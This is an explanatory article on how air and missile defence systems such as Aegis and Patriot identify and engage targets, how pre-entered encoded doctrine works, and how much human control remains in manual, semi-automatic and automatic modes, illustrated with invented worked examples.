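# Human control and encoded doctrine in automated weapon engagement decisions

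## How a missile defence engagement is decided

Air and missile defence systems use radars, computers, launchers and interceptors to find aircraft, missiles and rockets in flight and shoot them down before they reach a ship, a base or a city. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. The computers can use encoded doctrine, which is a set of rules that people wrote and switched on beforehand, to identify an object, rank it among other objects and, in some settings, fire at it.

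Militaries, lawyers and campaigners disagree over whether entering rules in advance amounts to human control of the shots that follow, and the answer depends a good deal on who does what and when. Strictly speaking, an engagement runs from the decision to fire at an object to the result of the shot, but most of what determines that decision happens earlier, while software and crew are still identifying the object. Governments keep many details secret, including detection ranges and the exact thresholds for calling an object hostile, so outsiders know the process mainly from manuals, official descriptions and accident inquiries.

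Automation entered air defence because attackers could arrive in large numbers and leave the defenders little time. The former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces the American effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the prospect of atomic attack from the air on the United States. The first large system built in response was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network for directing the country's air defence from the late 1950s. SAGE computers turned reports from radars around the edges of the country into tracks. A track is the system's running record of a detected object's position, speed, course, altitude and assigned identity. The computers then showed operators which defences were within range, and the operators gave the order. SAGE could later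 pass updates straight to the defending units without an operator in between. The US Navy began a smaller version for ships, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956.

### Four systems in service

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and the first ship to carry it entered service in 1983. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), a public fact file, its main radar can search, guide missiles and track more than 100 targets at the same time. The crew runs Aegis from the combat information centre, the room where they watch tracks and control weapons.

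Patriot is a mobile ground-based system that the US Army fielded in 1985 against aircraft and later modified to intercept ballistic missiles as well. A battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a shelter on a lorry. During an air battle, only the soldiers in that shelter staff the battery's equipment.

Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence against a missile that has passed its other defences. It was developed in response to the alarm caused in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles. A land version fires at rockets with rounds that self-destruct in the air.

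Iron Dome has defended Israel against short-range rockets since 2011. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery normally does not intercept rockets heading for open ground.

### Detection and tracking

*Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, part of a US Navy training manual, explains the sequence through an imaginary incident. A guided missile cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off the coast of a hostile "Nation Q" at two in the morning. A passive receiver, which detects signals without transmitting any, first picks up a radar emission from the direction of the coast. Its software compares the signal with stored radar types and puts a symbol on a display along the correct bearing. The crew now knows the object's direction but not its distance. Moments later the ship's long-range search radar detects a faint return, and the two detections together give the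 object's position. So far, the tactical action officer, who is responsible for the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, has done little except notify the captain.

Next the computer has to track the object by assigning each new radar measurement to the right track. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, describes the ideal as one track for each physical object. This is harder to achieve when aircraft fly close together, turn sharply or go a long time between measurements. The measurements are also noisy, so the software smooths them. Heavy smoothing gives a steady velocity, which helps to predict where the object will be a minute from now, but the estimate lags when the object turns. Light smoothing follows turns more closely but makes the estimate jitter. Combat systems therefore smooth the same data differently for different purposes, and the speed and course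 on an operator's screen are estimates.

Ships and batteries also share tracks over data links, and the reports arrive with different delays, errors and labels. Two units may give the same aircraft different track numbers or identify it differently. Operators watch for such conflicts and can correct them, but they start from a picture that the computer has built, and they could not build it fast enough themselves during a large raid.

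### Identification

The crew or the software must then decide whether the object is a threat, an airliner or harmless debris. In its field manual for air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) distinguishes classification, which establishes the kind of object (for instance, that a track is a cruise missile), from discrimination, which tells real objects of interest from others, such as an enemy aircraft from a decoy. No sensor directly measures allegiance or intention, so both software and crew infer identity from evidence that can be misleading.

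| Evidence | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Position | An aircraft inside a civil airway is probably civil | Airliners leave their airways to avoid weather, and some airfields serve both civil and military traffic |
| Speed | A very fast object is probably a missile | An airliner and a cruising fighter can fly at the same speed |
| Course | An object heading straight for the ship may be attacking it | A ship can lie under an ordinary air route |
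| Altitude | Flight just above the sea may be an attempt to stay below radar cover | Helicopters fly low, and airliners descend to land |
| Electronic emissions | A radar signal can match a type that a known aircraft or missile carries | Several countries may use the same radar, and an attacker can leave its radar off |
| IFF | A correct coded reply points strongly to a friend | Silence has many causes |

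The computer compares this evidence with its stored rules and with a map of expected traffic. In Bode and Watts's outline, it checks the object's path against engagement zones, which people draw up from the flight paths of civil and friendly military aircraft. It then gives the object a label, which for Patriot in the 1980s was one of six: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile. The crew can accept the label or change it. If time allows, they can also call the aircraft by radio or ask another unit what it sees.

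Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. It can identify only friends. An enemy will not give the right reply, but neither will a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, whose crew has switched it off or loaded the wrong code, or whose antenna faces away. An airliner answers civil challenges but lacks the secret military codes. A missing reply may also be the fault of the equipment that sends the challenge.

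The probability that an aircraft is hostile if it fails to reply depends on the proportion of all aircraft in the area that are hostile. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 aircraft tracks are hostile, no hostile aircraft replies, and 5 per cent of the others fail to reply. The silent tracks are then 20 hostile aircraft and 49 harmless ones, so a silent track has about a 29 per cent probability of being hostile. If half of the 1,000 were hostile, that probability would be about 95 per cent, even though the radio evidence would be the same. A crew that expects a raid will therefore treat silence as near-proof that an aircraft is hostile, and will greatly overestimate the probability if there is no raid.

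### Ranking, weapon choice and permission to fire

When there are several threatening tracks, the system has to rank them. The U.S. Army defines threat evaluation as working out the threat's intended target, its predicted point of impact and its time of arrival. The nearest object need not come first. In another invented example, an object 20 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres a second arrives in 80 seconds, while one 40 kilometres away and closing at 800 metres a second arrives in 50. Bode and Watts divide the process into three stages, and ranking is the only stage to which they assign no human operator. The command computer ranks the targets by parameters that people programmed earlier. Their scheme is simplified, and a crew can often depart from the computer's order, but people under pressure are likely to start at the top of the list.

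Accounts differ on who chooses the weapon, but they are compatible because crews can set how much Aegis does automatically. In *The shield of the fleet*, an official US Navy article, Watermolen (2025) writes that Aegis operators select the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and the point of intercept. In *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, an interview in The War Zone, Rich Calabrese of the manufacturer Lockheed Martin describes software that pairs weapons with targets itself, comparing the use of a long-range missile now with waiting for a later shot. He says the operator can see the reasons for the software's choice and object. As the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin has a motive to stress what its software can do.

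Permission to shoot has a separate source, the rules of engagement, which are orders from a government or commander on when force may be used. People write these rules for other people, who must use judgement in applying them. In a US theatre of operations, the joint force commander, who leads all the services there, appoints an area air defence commander, who sets the rules of engagement for air and missile defence. An army officer may therefore command a Patriot unit while somebody outside the unit controls when it fires. When an air battle intensifies, the US Army allows commanders to delegate the authority to approve particular engagements as far down as the leader of a single team with short-range missiles.

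Air defenders also work under a weapons control status, a standing order on how freely they may fire. Higher commanders set it through their air defence plans and orders, and can change it as the situation changes. It has three settings:

- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets that they have positively identified as hostile.
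- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly, within the rules of engagement.

Weapons free allows a crew to fire on an unknown track, which weapons tight forbids, so a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is at far greater risk under weapons free. The U.S. Air Force treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, although it may not extend to the defence of others. A crew that believes a missile is coming at it may therefore fire under any status, even weapons hold, and that belief depends on the same uncertain identification.

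### Firing and assessment

A track accurate enough for watching an object is often too rough to guide a weapon to it, so before launch the system usually spends more radar time on the target and updates the track more often until it is accurate enough. The computer then calculates acceptable launch times and intercept points, prepares the missile in its launcher and, once it has the order, ignites the motor. The mode the crew has selected determines whether that order comes from a person who approves the shot or from rules that run unless a person stops them.

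After launch, some missiles steer by target data or commands from the ship or battery. Others, such as the Stinger, a small shoulder-fired missile, home in on the target without further input from the person who fired them.

In the assessment step, the crew or the system judges whether the shot worked and whether to fire again. On the cruiser off Nation Q, the signs of a hit might be that the radar follows the target down to the sea and the listening receiver stops detecting a signal. The method of fire determines how much checking is possible. With shoot-look-shoot, the crew or the system checks the result of the first shot before firing a second. A salvo launches two missiles almost at once because there is no time to check in between, which wastes a missile whenever the first would have been enough.

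Navies and armies prefer to have several chances to stop each target. Bath gives a simplified formula for the probability of destroying every object in a raid: [1 − (1 − p)^L]^T, where p is the chance that one layer of defence destroys one target, L is the number of layers and T is the number of targets. With five targets and a p of 0.7, chosen only for illustration, one layer stops the whole raid about 17 per cent of the time, two layers 62 per cent and three layers 87 per cent. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, which is more plausible when they use different technologies, such as missiles in one and jamming in another.

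To get three chances, however, the defenders must fire the outermost layer early, when the evidence of the target's identity is weakest and it may be an airliner. Identification becomes more certain as the target comes closer and the sensors collect more measurements, but a crew that waits for this may lose the chance to use that layer.

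## What encoded doctrine is and how it works

A crew can settle part of this trade-off before any target appears by entering rules into the combat system. In Aegis, each rule is a doctrine statement, which is a set of conditions and the action that follows when a track meets them. The conditions use values the system can measure or look up, such as speed, altitude or an IFF reply. The action can range from changing a symbol on a screen to launching a missile.

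In its simplest form, a doctrine statement reads: if a track meets condition A and condition B and condition C, do X. If any condition fails, the rule does not trigger the action. A track that barely meets all the conditions gets the same response as one that meets them by a wide margin. In *Next Generation Combat Systems*, a briefing from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues (2005) proposed a broader set of such rules for future warships and compared them to the automated doctrine in Aegis. Each rule would tie specific observable events to an action, such as issuing an alert, making a recommendation, highlighting a symbol or changing the settings of another part of the system.

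### Other things that resemble encoded doctrine

The word "doctrine" is a little unfortunate, because navies already use it for published guidance on how to fight. *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, a set of US Navy training notes, describes a warship's fighting doctrine as a large collection of publications and instructions that explain how to fight the ship. The baseline guidance for surface warships is to fight offensively, take the initiative and inform superiors of the results. A computer could not execute this as written, so an officer has to work out what it implies for a particular ship in particular waters, and may then enter a doctrine statement as one small result.

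Rules of engagement are also written for people, and they have an authority that encoded doctrine lacks. Suppose a government forbids its ships to fire at aircraft outside a declared zone. The crew can add this ban to a doctrine statement as a condition on position, but the ban binds the captain whether or not they do. If the crew forgets, the system may carry out an engagement that the rules prohibit.

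Fire-control calculations are also distinct from doctrine. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, writes that once radar directed the weapons, people could no longer manage the whole process from detection to engagement by hand. Computers took over the calculations that coordinate radar and missile. With good data, the calculation of an intercept point has a correct answer. Somebody has to choose whether a ship should treat everything below 1,000 metres as a possible threat, because that question has no such answer and involves trading the risk of being hit against the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

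A learned classifier is software that derives its criteria from training examples, such as thousands of radar returns that people have labeled as birds or drones. In encoded doctrine, by contrast, a person chose each limit and other people can read it. A doctrine statement could use a classifier's output as one of its conditions.

Encoded doctrine also differs from ordinary program code in who can change it. The US defence department has historically built the behaviour of its command systems into executable code, which makes that behaviour hard to change, according to *Toward a Standard Rule Language for Semantic Integration of the DoD Enterprise*. The paper, from MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, argues for keeping the rules separate from the code. Aegis doctrine has some of this separation, because a crew can change a value on an input screen without waiting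 for programmers to rebuild the software, although programmers still determine which conditions the screen offers.

### The Aegis rule types

Much of the public account of these rules comes from a master's thesis, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003). Sharif Calfee, a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulated the eleven-member air defence team of an Aegis cruiser. He interviewed instructors from the Navy's Aegis training centre and replaced classified performance figures with simplified models. The thesis is therefore good evidence of how people who used the system understood it in 2003, but it is less authoritative than a manual, and the Navy has upgraded Aegis since.

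Calfee defines Aegis doctrine as parameters that the watch team, meaning the sailors on duty in the combat information centre, determines beforehand and enters into the weapon system. He lists five types. Three of them help to sort tracks, and he calls these non-weapons doctrine:

- **IFF doctrine** automatically challenges aircraft within the ranges and bearings that the team has set. Otherwise a sailor, the identification supervisor, has to send the challenges to unknown aircraft.
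- **Identification doctrine** assigns an identity to tracks that meet criteria such as altitude, speed and course.
- **Drop-track doctrine** removes tracks that are probably clutter, meaning false radar returns, before they take up space on the screens and the attention of the crew.

Calfee writes that crews typically use identification doctrine to pick out neutral aircraft such as airliners, because airliners fly in fairly predictable ways. This use mostly clears aircraft of suspicion and leaves the crew more time for unusual ones. Identification doctrine can also assign labels including friend, unknown and hostile, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study adds that crews can activate the three kinds of sorting doctrine singly or together.

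The other two types, Auto SM (named after the Standard Missile) and Auto-Special, are weapons doctrine. Both respond to an object whose measurements fit the team's parameters for a dangerous and imminent threat. Calfee says they are meant to reduce reaction time and human error, and he thinks they help most when a threat approaches quickly or the ship detects it very late.

Kahn and colleagues distinguish Auto SM from Auto-Special more sharply than Calfee does. In their table, Auto SM identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must then engage them manually, while Auto-Special fires at targets that meet the parameters unless a person halts the engagement. Calfee writes that weapons doctrine, depending on how the team specifies it, either prepares the missile system until only a button press remains or completes the engagement itself. His description does not assign one outcome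 to Auto SM and the other to Auto-Special, or mention the option to halt. Kahn and colleagues cite both Calfee and a 1991 Navy training manual, so they may have taken the sharper division from the manual. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the crew can choose in advance whether a matching track produces a prompt or a launch. They do not confirm it independently, because Kahn and colleagues rely partly on Calfee.

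### Patriot's stored criteria

Patriot similarly sorts tracks by stored criteria. Drawing on a 1987 Army field manual, Kahn and colleagues write that its software can identify a track automatically from its location (including its position relative to the engagement zones), speed, IFF replies and electronic emissions. Their list for Aegis identification doctrine is almost the same, but has course instead of emissions. For engagements, Patriot also compares threats with set parameters.

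The criteria must also fit the place where the battery is deployed. A 1997 Army manual that Kahn and colleagues quote describes controls that commanders develop for a particular theatre and introduce quickly to reduce the risk of fratricide, the shooting down of one's own or allied forces. These include rules of engagement, weapons control status and airspace control orders, which assign friendly pilots their routes and altitudes. They also include self-defence engagement criteria, the conditions under which a unit may treat an object as attacking it.

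A friendly pilot's safety can thus depend on whether the pilot and the battery have the same version of a plan. Suppose the air force moves a return corridor ten kilometres to the north, and the pilots receive the new map while one battery keeps the old one. The battery's software will then place a pilot who follows orders exactly outside the corridor, because it is correctly applying its criteria to out-of-date information.

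### Who enters a rule and who can switch it off

Public sources describe the last steps most clearly. On Calfee's cruiser, the combat systems coordinator enters, activates and deactivates doctrine for weapons, IFF and identification. The coordinator also deals with faults in the combat equipment, including the data links and the IFF system.

Watch teams and Navy commands appear to share the work of writing the rules. Calfee has the watch team set the parameters, but he also mentions Navy commands that formulate doctrine and could use his simulation to test changes before introducing them to the fleet. A ship's team probably adapts guidance from ashore to local conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for manuals on ships' combat systems, is consistent with this. It refers to a "doctrine management function" through which people enter doctrine by hand to adjust the system's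 automated reactions to threats and tactical conditions. It also requires one volume of the manual to set out what the combat system can and cannot do, partly so that personnel can develop doctrine for their own ship.

It is less clear who must approve a doctrine statement before the coordinator activates it. In Calfee's team, the force tactical action officer runs air defence for the whole group of ships, makes the final decision to release weapons, and can overrule decisions at lower levels. Given this division of duties, the coordinator probably needs the consent of that officer or the captain to activate an automatic firing rule.

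A person can deactivate a doctrine statement or halt a single engagement. Deactivating the statement prevents it from acting on later tracks. Halting an engagement stops one shot but leaves the statement active, so the next matching track may start another engagement. When a higher commander changes the weapons control status from free to tight, the crew must comply at once, but an active doctrine statement stays the same until somebody changes or deactivates it.

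### How one rule's output becomes another's input

The rule types work in sequence. IFF doctrine triggers the challenge, and the system records the reply, or the lack of one, in the track. Identification doctrine combines this with location, speed and course to produce an identity label. If a weapons statement includes identity as a condition, the label helps determine whether the system fires.

Errors can pass from one rule to the next even when each rule looks sensible. In an invented case, the crew limits automatic IFF challenges to the eastern half of the sky, where it expects an attack, because an enemy might detect the radio transmissions. A friendly aircraft arrives from the west. The system does not challenge it, so there is no reply. An identification rule labels any fast, low, approaching aircraft without a friendly reply as hostile, and a weapons rule applies to hostile tracks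 within 30 kilometres. The label that reaches the weapons rule does not show that the aircraft was never challenged. A careful designer would store "not challenged" separately from "no reply", and a careful crew would write the identification rule to treat them differently, but both have to anticipate the problem.

Drop-track doctrine can cause the opposite error by removing a real object as clutter. The object may then never reach the rules or people that would otherwise have dealt with it.

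### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the rule is simpler than any that a navy would be likely to use. The system engages a track if it is closing, faster than 100 metres a second, below 1,000 metres, within 30 kilometres and has given no friendly IFF reply. Only the secret military code counts as a friendly reply. Four objects approach the ship:

| Track | Speed | Altitude | Distance | Friendly reply | Condition it fails | Result |
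|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 280 m/s | 10 m | 25 km | No | None | Engage |
| Climbing airliner | 170 m/s | 3,000 m | 20 km | No | Altitude | No action |
| Returning friendly jet with a failed transponder | 130 m/s | 400 m | 15 km | No | None | Engage |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s | 200 m | 12 km | No | Speed | No action |

The rule works as intended against the missile, which would reach the ship in about 89 seconds. It also excludes the airliner, but only because of the airliner's altitude. The airliner meets the other four conditions, including the one on military codes, since it has none to give. Another airliner descending past 900 metres at 110 metres a second, towards an airport behind the ship, would meet all five.

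The crew could exempt aircraft that answer the civil challenge, but an attacker could then send a civil reply. Similarly, Calfee explains that the sailors in his simulation trust an aircraft's radar emissions more than some IFF replies because a pilot can alter a reply, while the emissions are hard to fake and the ship detects them with its own equipment.

The result is a disaster for the friendly jet, although the software has not malfunctioned. The jet is slower and higher than the missile, but the rule treats them alike because both meet every condition. Calfee's team includes a sailor, known as Red Crown, who checks the identity of aircraft returning to the carrier and speaks to their pilots. Red Crown could recognise the jet by voice and have its track marked as a friend. But the mark would make no difference in this example, because the rule checks the IFF reply, not the assigned identity.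 The crew could add a sixth condition, that nobody has labelled the track a friend. That would save the jet if the label was in place before the other conditions were met, which for an aircraft already flying low and fast means before it comes within 30 kilometres.

If "closing" means only that the distance is shrinking, it includes an aircraft that will pass the ship at a distance of 12 kilometres. After coming within 30 kilometres, that aircraft flies √(30² − 12²), or about 27.5 kilometres, before it starts to move away, which takes about three and a half minutes at 130 metres a second. A condition based on how near the aircraft's present course will bring it to the ship would fit the purpose better, although the pilot can change that value with one turn.

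The drone falls outside the rule because it is too slow. If the crew lowers the minimum speed from 100 to 40 metres a second, the rule will cover the drone, but also everything else between those speeds that flies low towards the ship without a military reply. That includes most helicopters, many light aircraft and airliners about to land. The friendly jet slows to about 70 metres a second to land, which would have taken it outside the old rule, but it now remains a target until it touches down.

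The effect on the crew's error rate depends on the traffic. Suppose that one day 2 attack drones, 25 civil helicopters serving oil platforms, 8 light aircraft and 1 naval helicopter with a faulty transponder approach the ship at 40 to 100 metres a second, and all of them meet the other four conditions. The new rule engages all 36, of which 2 are hostile, whereas the old rule would have engaged none. Far from any coast, the same change might add almost nothing except drones to the targets engaged, so we can't judge the rule without knowing where the ship is.

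Each of the several ways to repair the rule has a drawback. The crew could exclude the helicopter route, but a drone could then fly along it. They could write a separate rule for slow objects that applies only within 5 kilometres and alerts them instead of firing. A drone at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover that distance, which gives a person some time to look at the evidence, though not much if ten drones arrive together. Lowering the speed threshold in the weapons rule won't help if an existing drop-track rule removes anything slower than 60 metres a second as clutter, because the drone's track will be deleted before the weapons rule can apply to it.

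### What is lost between the order and the rule

American rules of engagement allow commanders to act in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent, which is roughly the threat of imminent use of force. Judging intent means predicting what somebody will do, so a doctrine statement has to use proxies, which are measurable values that often accompany hostile intent. In the worked example, the five conditions are the entire definition of a threat.

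Calfee's simulation illustrates how poorly a proxy can indicate intent. Some of the hostile aircraft fly towards the cruiser or the carrier, fast or slow and high or low, and launch a missile. Others make the same kinds of approach but turn back without attacking. Until one aircraft launches or the other turns, their speed, course and altitude may be identical, and a system applying a rule based only on those values must then engage both or neither. A human commander cannot observe the pilot's intent directly either, but can use information for which the rule has no condition, such as an intelligence report, a recent history of harmless approaches, or a voice on the radio that sounds confused.

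A commander can also seek more evidence before deciding. The officers in Calfee's simulation can have a sailor question an aircraft by radio or issue a warning, or they can send a fighter to look at it. The invented rule contains none of these steps. They would probably be useless against a missile 89 seconds away, and the reason for having an automatic rule is to skip them. A single radio call might have been enough for the friendly jet if its radio still worked.

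People also weigh the evidence differently as the danger grows. Calfee's simulated officers score an aircraft on seven kinds of evidence, including altitude, point of origin and response to a warning, then label it based on the total score and the general threat level. An aircraft that scores 460 is neutral at threat level white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red, even if its behavior is the same. Calfee chose these numbers for his simulation, so they aren't evidence of the Navy's real limits, but they show how the same evidence can mean different things in different situations. A doctrine statement with fixed limits can account for this only if the crew prepares versions for different situations and switches between them in time. A rule that was reasonable during a raid may be dangerous an hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning with damaged equipment.

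Translating an order into a rule loses something, but it also makes officers more precise. To enter a limit of 1,000 metres, they have to say exactly what they regard as threatening, and they can argue about it when they are not under fire. If an order refers only to hostile intent, two officers on the same ship may have quite different ideas of what it permits and not find out until an aircraft is approaching.

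### How an active rule shapes the commander's decision

A doctrine statement can affect a decision that formally remains with the commander. When identification doctrine has marked a track as hostile, the officer sees that label at a glance but has to look further for the measurements behind it. Drop-track doctrine has a less visible effect, since an officer cannot question the removal of a track that never appeared on the screen. But sorting rules also spare the crew much routine work, such as examining airliners, which gives officers more time for an aircraft that fits no pattern.

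Ranking also matters. In the worked example, the missile would arrive in 89 seconds, the friendly jet in 115 and the drone in 240. A list sorted by arrival time puts the jet above the drone, although the drone is a threat and the jet is not. The order is correct, but a hurried officer could mistake the list for a list of enemies.

The largest effect is on what happens if nobody acts. In Calfee's team, the ship's tactical action officer normally authorises a missile launch to defend the ship, the anti-air warfare coordinator passes on the authority and the missile systems supervisor fires. If any of them hesitates, the missile stays in its launcher. Under an Auto-Special rule of the kind that Kahn and colleagues describe, the missile launches unless somebody intervenes. An officer who is 50 per cent sure that a track is hostile might neither order a launch nor stop one, so the missile could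 stay in its launcher under the normal procedure but launch under the Auto-Special rule.

To use the power to intervene, the officer has to foresee what the system is about to do. Schmid and colleagues wrote that answering the question "what will the system do if I leave it alone" is not trivial, and they thought it would become harder as automation grew. If a crew can switch each of ten doctrine statements on or off separately, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The crew will use only a few of these, but the officer on watch must know which one is active and work out how its rules will interact on tracks that their writers did not anticipate.

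## Degrees of human control over firing

The engagement mode determines whether the officer on watch must act to cause a shot or to prevent one. In manual engagement, a person chooses the target and orders the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement and a person must approve it. In automatic mode, the system fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless a person stops it.

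In the debate on autonomous weapons, a person is "in the loop" if the engagement cannot proceed without them, as in manual and semi-automatic engagement. A person is "on the loop" if the engagement proceeds by itself but they can halt it, as in automatic mode. People are "out of the loop" when they cannot intervene, which in practice includes having the means to intervene but not the time. Engineers also use the terms "control by consent" and "control by exception". Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a class presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pairs Patriot's semi-automatic mode with consent and its automatic mode with exception.

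Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, argues that moving from in the loop to on the loop changes the operator's job from carrying out the engagement to watching a machine carry it out and having to notice when something is wrong. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He adds that a Patriot operator can still abort a missile after launch.

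### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In its usual modern form, the scale runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
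4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Semi-automatic mode is level 5 and automatic mode is normally level 6. Manual engagement can fall between levels 1 and 4, since an officer who works down a computer's ranked list is already getting considerable help. The 1978 version of level 6 requires the computer to inform the person in plenty of time to stop the action, while the modern version requires only a limited time. An automatic mode that allows a few seconds for a veto would satisfy the modern wording but would hardly meet the 1978 one.

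The modern version of the levels-of-automation scale comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They argued that one number cannot describe how automated a whole system is, because designers can automate each of a task's four stages to a different degree. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

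Patriot, for example, has separate settings for identification and engagement. In Kahn and colleagues' table, identification can be manual or automatic, and engagement can be semi-automatic or automatic, which makes four combinations. If a crew chooses automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, the soldier who approves a shot is in the loop at the third stage, but the software has already done most of the analysis and supplied the label that makes the shot look right. If the crew chooses manual identification and automatic engagement, a soldier who labels a track hostile might start an engagement without giving an order to fire.

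### Which modes each system offers

A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody had authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic and a greater chance of misidentifying it. Hawley mainly objects that the automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

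With Aegis, the degree of human control depends on the doctrine statement. Kahn and colleagues treat Auto SM, which prompts the crew, as the counterpart of Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and Auto-Special, which fires unless somebody intervenes, as the counterpart of Patriot's automatic mode. In principle, a crew could therefore use an automatic rule for very fast objects just above the sea and decide on all other shots itself.

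The public evidence is thinner for the other systems. Bode and Watts call Phalanx highly automated, and public descriptions generally say that it can search, track, fire and assess the result by itself once a crew has put it in automatic mode. Descriptions of the land-based version usually include a soldier who confirms the target before the gun fires. An obvious reason is that friendly aircraft fly over the base. Accounts of Iron Dome generally say that an operator approves the interception, though some say it also has an automatic setting. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the automated features of 28 systems, compiled from open sources. Such sources can show what a manufacturer or a military says a system can do, but they are much weaker evidence of which mode crews select in combat.

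### Army and Navy defaults

The US Army and Navy have had similar settings for decades but, according to Kahn and colleagues, have adopted nearly opposite policies. The Army's 2002 manual for Patriot units made automatic engagement the default.

This reversed the Army's original policy. Studies that Hawley took part in before and during Patriot's introduction suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its software handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because people could not direct each step of such an engagement quickly enough. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the results after the war and began to rely on the mode without good reason.

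The passage that Kahn and colleagues quote from the 2002 manual makes the same point about ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide. This time pressure is a good reason to automate shots at ballistic missiles but a poor reason to automate shots at aircraft, which are slower and more likely to be friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol in the 2003 Iraq war as "largely automatic". It considered this design necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to that war, in which Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. It recommended that operators have more oversight and control.

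The 2002 default is also a poor guide to later practice. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. A battery in automatic mode may therefore still need outside permission to fire.

The Navy's preference for decisions by the crew is harder to establish, because Kahn and colleagues infer it from staffing, doctrine and training. They note that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They also quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns crews that the IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. But the same passage requires the crew to assume that the contact is an enemy if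 time is short and no correct reply comes. A preference for human judgement therefore does not guarantee restraint, since the Navy gave its sailors a rule that a computer could have applied just as well.

Control by exception also exists between people. *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* (Williams, 2011) describes the Navy's principle of "command by negation", under which subordinates act on the commander's stated objectives unless the commander overrules them. Williams, a vice admiral, supports leaving execution to lower levels in missile defence because a ship may have only seconds to engage. The ship's captain may therefore need the authority to fire, although strategic considerations can move that authority up to the highest level. An admiral may thus control a captain by exception while the captain controls each launch by consent. "Human on the loop" would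 then describe only the admiral's position.

The services' habits may partly reflect the size of their teams. Bertuccelli describes two people at Patriot's controls, an officer who identifies targets and decides on engagements and an assistant who fires the missile. Calfee's simulated Aegis team had eleven members. A larger team can divide up the checking, which made the Navy's preference easier to follow. The difference in policy was still a choice, since the Army could have restricted the automatic mode to ballistic missiles or put more people in the decision chain.

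### How much time a veto leaves

We can estimate how long people have by working backwards from the interception. All the values below are illustrative. A ship's radar cannot detect a low missile until it comes over the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. With an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres.

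Suppose that the system needs 10 seconds to form a track, that the interception must take place at least 5 kilometres from the ship, and that the interceptor averages 800 metres a second. The time left for people is then

(d − k)/v − s − k/u,

where d is the distance of the horizon, k is the minimum distance for interception, v is the missile's speed, s is the time to form a track and u is the interceptor's speed.

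| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from the horizon to 5 km | 75 s | 25 s |
| Less the time to form a track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 6 s | 6 s |
| Time left for people | 59 s | 9 s |

A trained officer with 59 seconds can read the track's history, ask a colleague and perhaps make one radio call, but one with 9 seconds can do little except look at the label and choose whether to press a button. Bertuccelli roughly estimates that a Patriot crew needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, check the predicted impact point and confirm the target's identity. This estimate is for a different system and comes from a class presentation, which is modest evidence, but even its low end is more than 9 seconds.

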